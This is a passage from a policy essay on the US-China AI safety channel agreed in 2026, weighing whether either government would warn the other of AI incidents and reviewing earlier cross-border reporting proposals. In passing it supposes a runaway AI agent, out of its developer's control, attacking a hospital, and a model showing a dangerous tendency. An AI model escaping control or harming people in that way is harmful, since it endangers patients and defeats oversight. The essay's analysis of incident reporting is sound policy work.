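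Both governments at least recognise the problem. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An AI incident that looked like a cyberattack could easily become a military matter, so the memorandum may prove as important as the AI channel.

### Would either side send a warning?

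Supporters of the channel think that regular contact would make a warning more likely. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written before the agreement became public, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) called for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the new emphasis on working-level contact could make stability more durable. Officials who already exchange messages regularly know whom to call, and a warning from them looks less like an admission of fault.

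China Economic Net made a similar case in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), arguing that sharing experience and assessing risks together would reduce misjudgements. It listed sudden hazards among the subjects for joint work.

Beijing's self-interest is a better reason to expect a warning. If American investigators trace the attack on the hospital to servers in Hangzhou, they may assume that the Chinese state ordered it. A prompt call explaining that an agent is out of control would embarrass Beijing, but it might prevent retaliation. This reasoning applies only to incidents that cross borders and that Americans would probably discover anyway, so it gives Beijing no reason to report Case A.

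Even a prompt call might not be enough. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, EconoTimes reports. An American official who received a call might reasonably wonder whether it was cover for a real attack. The United States and the Soviet Union partly dealt with a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, but nobody has published an equivalent list for AI.

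An honest warning would also give the Americans useful intelligence, since it could show what a Chinese model can do, which software flaw it exploited and how long its developer took to notice. A Chinese official could also expect the Americans to cite news of a runaway agent when they next argue for chip controls. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and on 20 November Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

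The US government would face most of the same temptations. Its National Security Agency reportedly used a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. A government that kept such a flaw from an American company might not want to explain an AI model's new method of attack to Beijing. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

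The White House might not know about an American incident either. Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to a state office, which may pass the reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. The main difference is that American developers and victims are freer to publish than Chinese ones, so Beijing could learn of many American incidents from the news, while Washington would rely more on Beijing to tell it about Chinese incidents.

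Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. This seems the most realistic first step. The two governments could test the channel every month and exchange reports on incidents that are already public. This would show whether each side responds, but not that either would admit to a secret failure.

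### Earlier proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The idea of reporting AI incidents across borders predates the channel. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence researchers, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Their proposal would have covered drones and robotic ships but not companies' chatbots.

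A group of Chinese and Western scientists made a broader proposal in Venice in September 2024. They wanted an international body through which national AI safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs that would require a response). The September 2026 agreement includes nothing like tripwires, which could cover Case A because a model can show a dangerous tendency without harming anyone.

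China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance but is willing to keep talking to the United States, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September. He was answering a reporter who asked whether the bilateral dialogue was sufficient (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

Premier Li Qiang proposed a wider body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host its headquarters in the city. China has potential partners for such a body, having formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference a year later (Asia Times, 2026). But there seems to be no published plan for the organization to collect incident reports or share them among members. A country that relies on Chinese models would have good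 reason to ask for one, since it has no agreement of its own under which Beijing would warn it about a dangerous agent.
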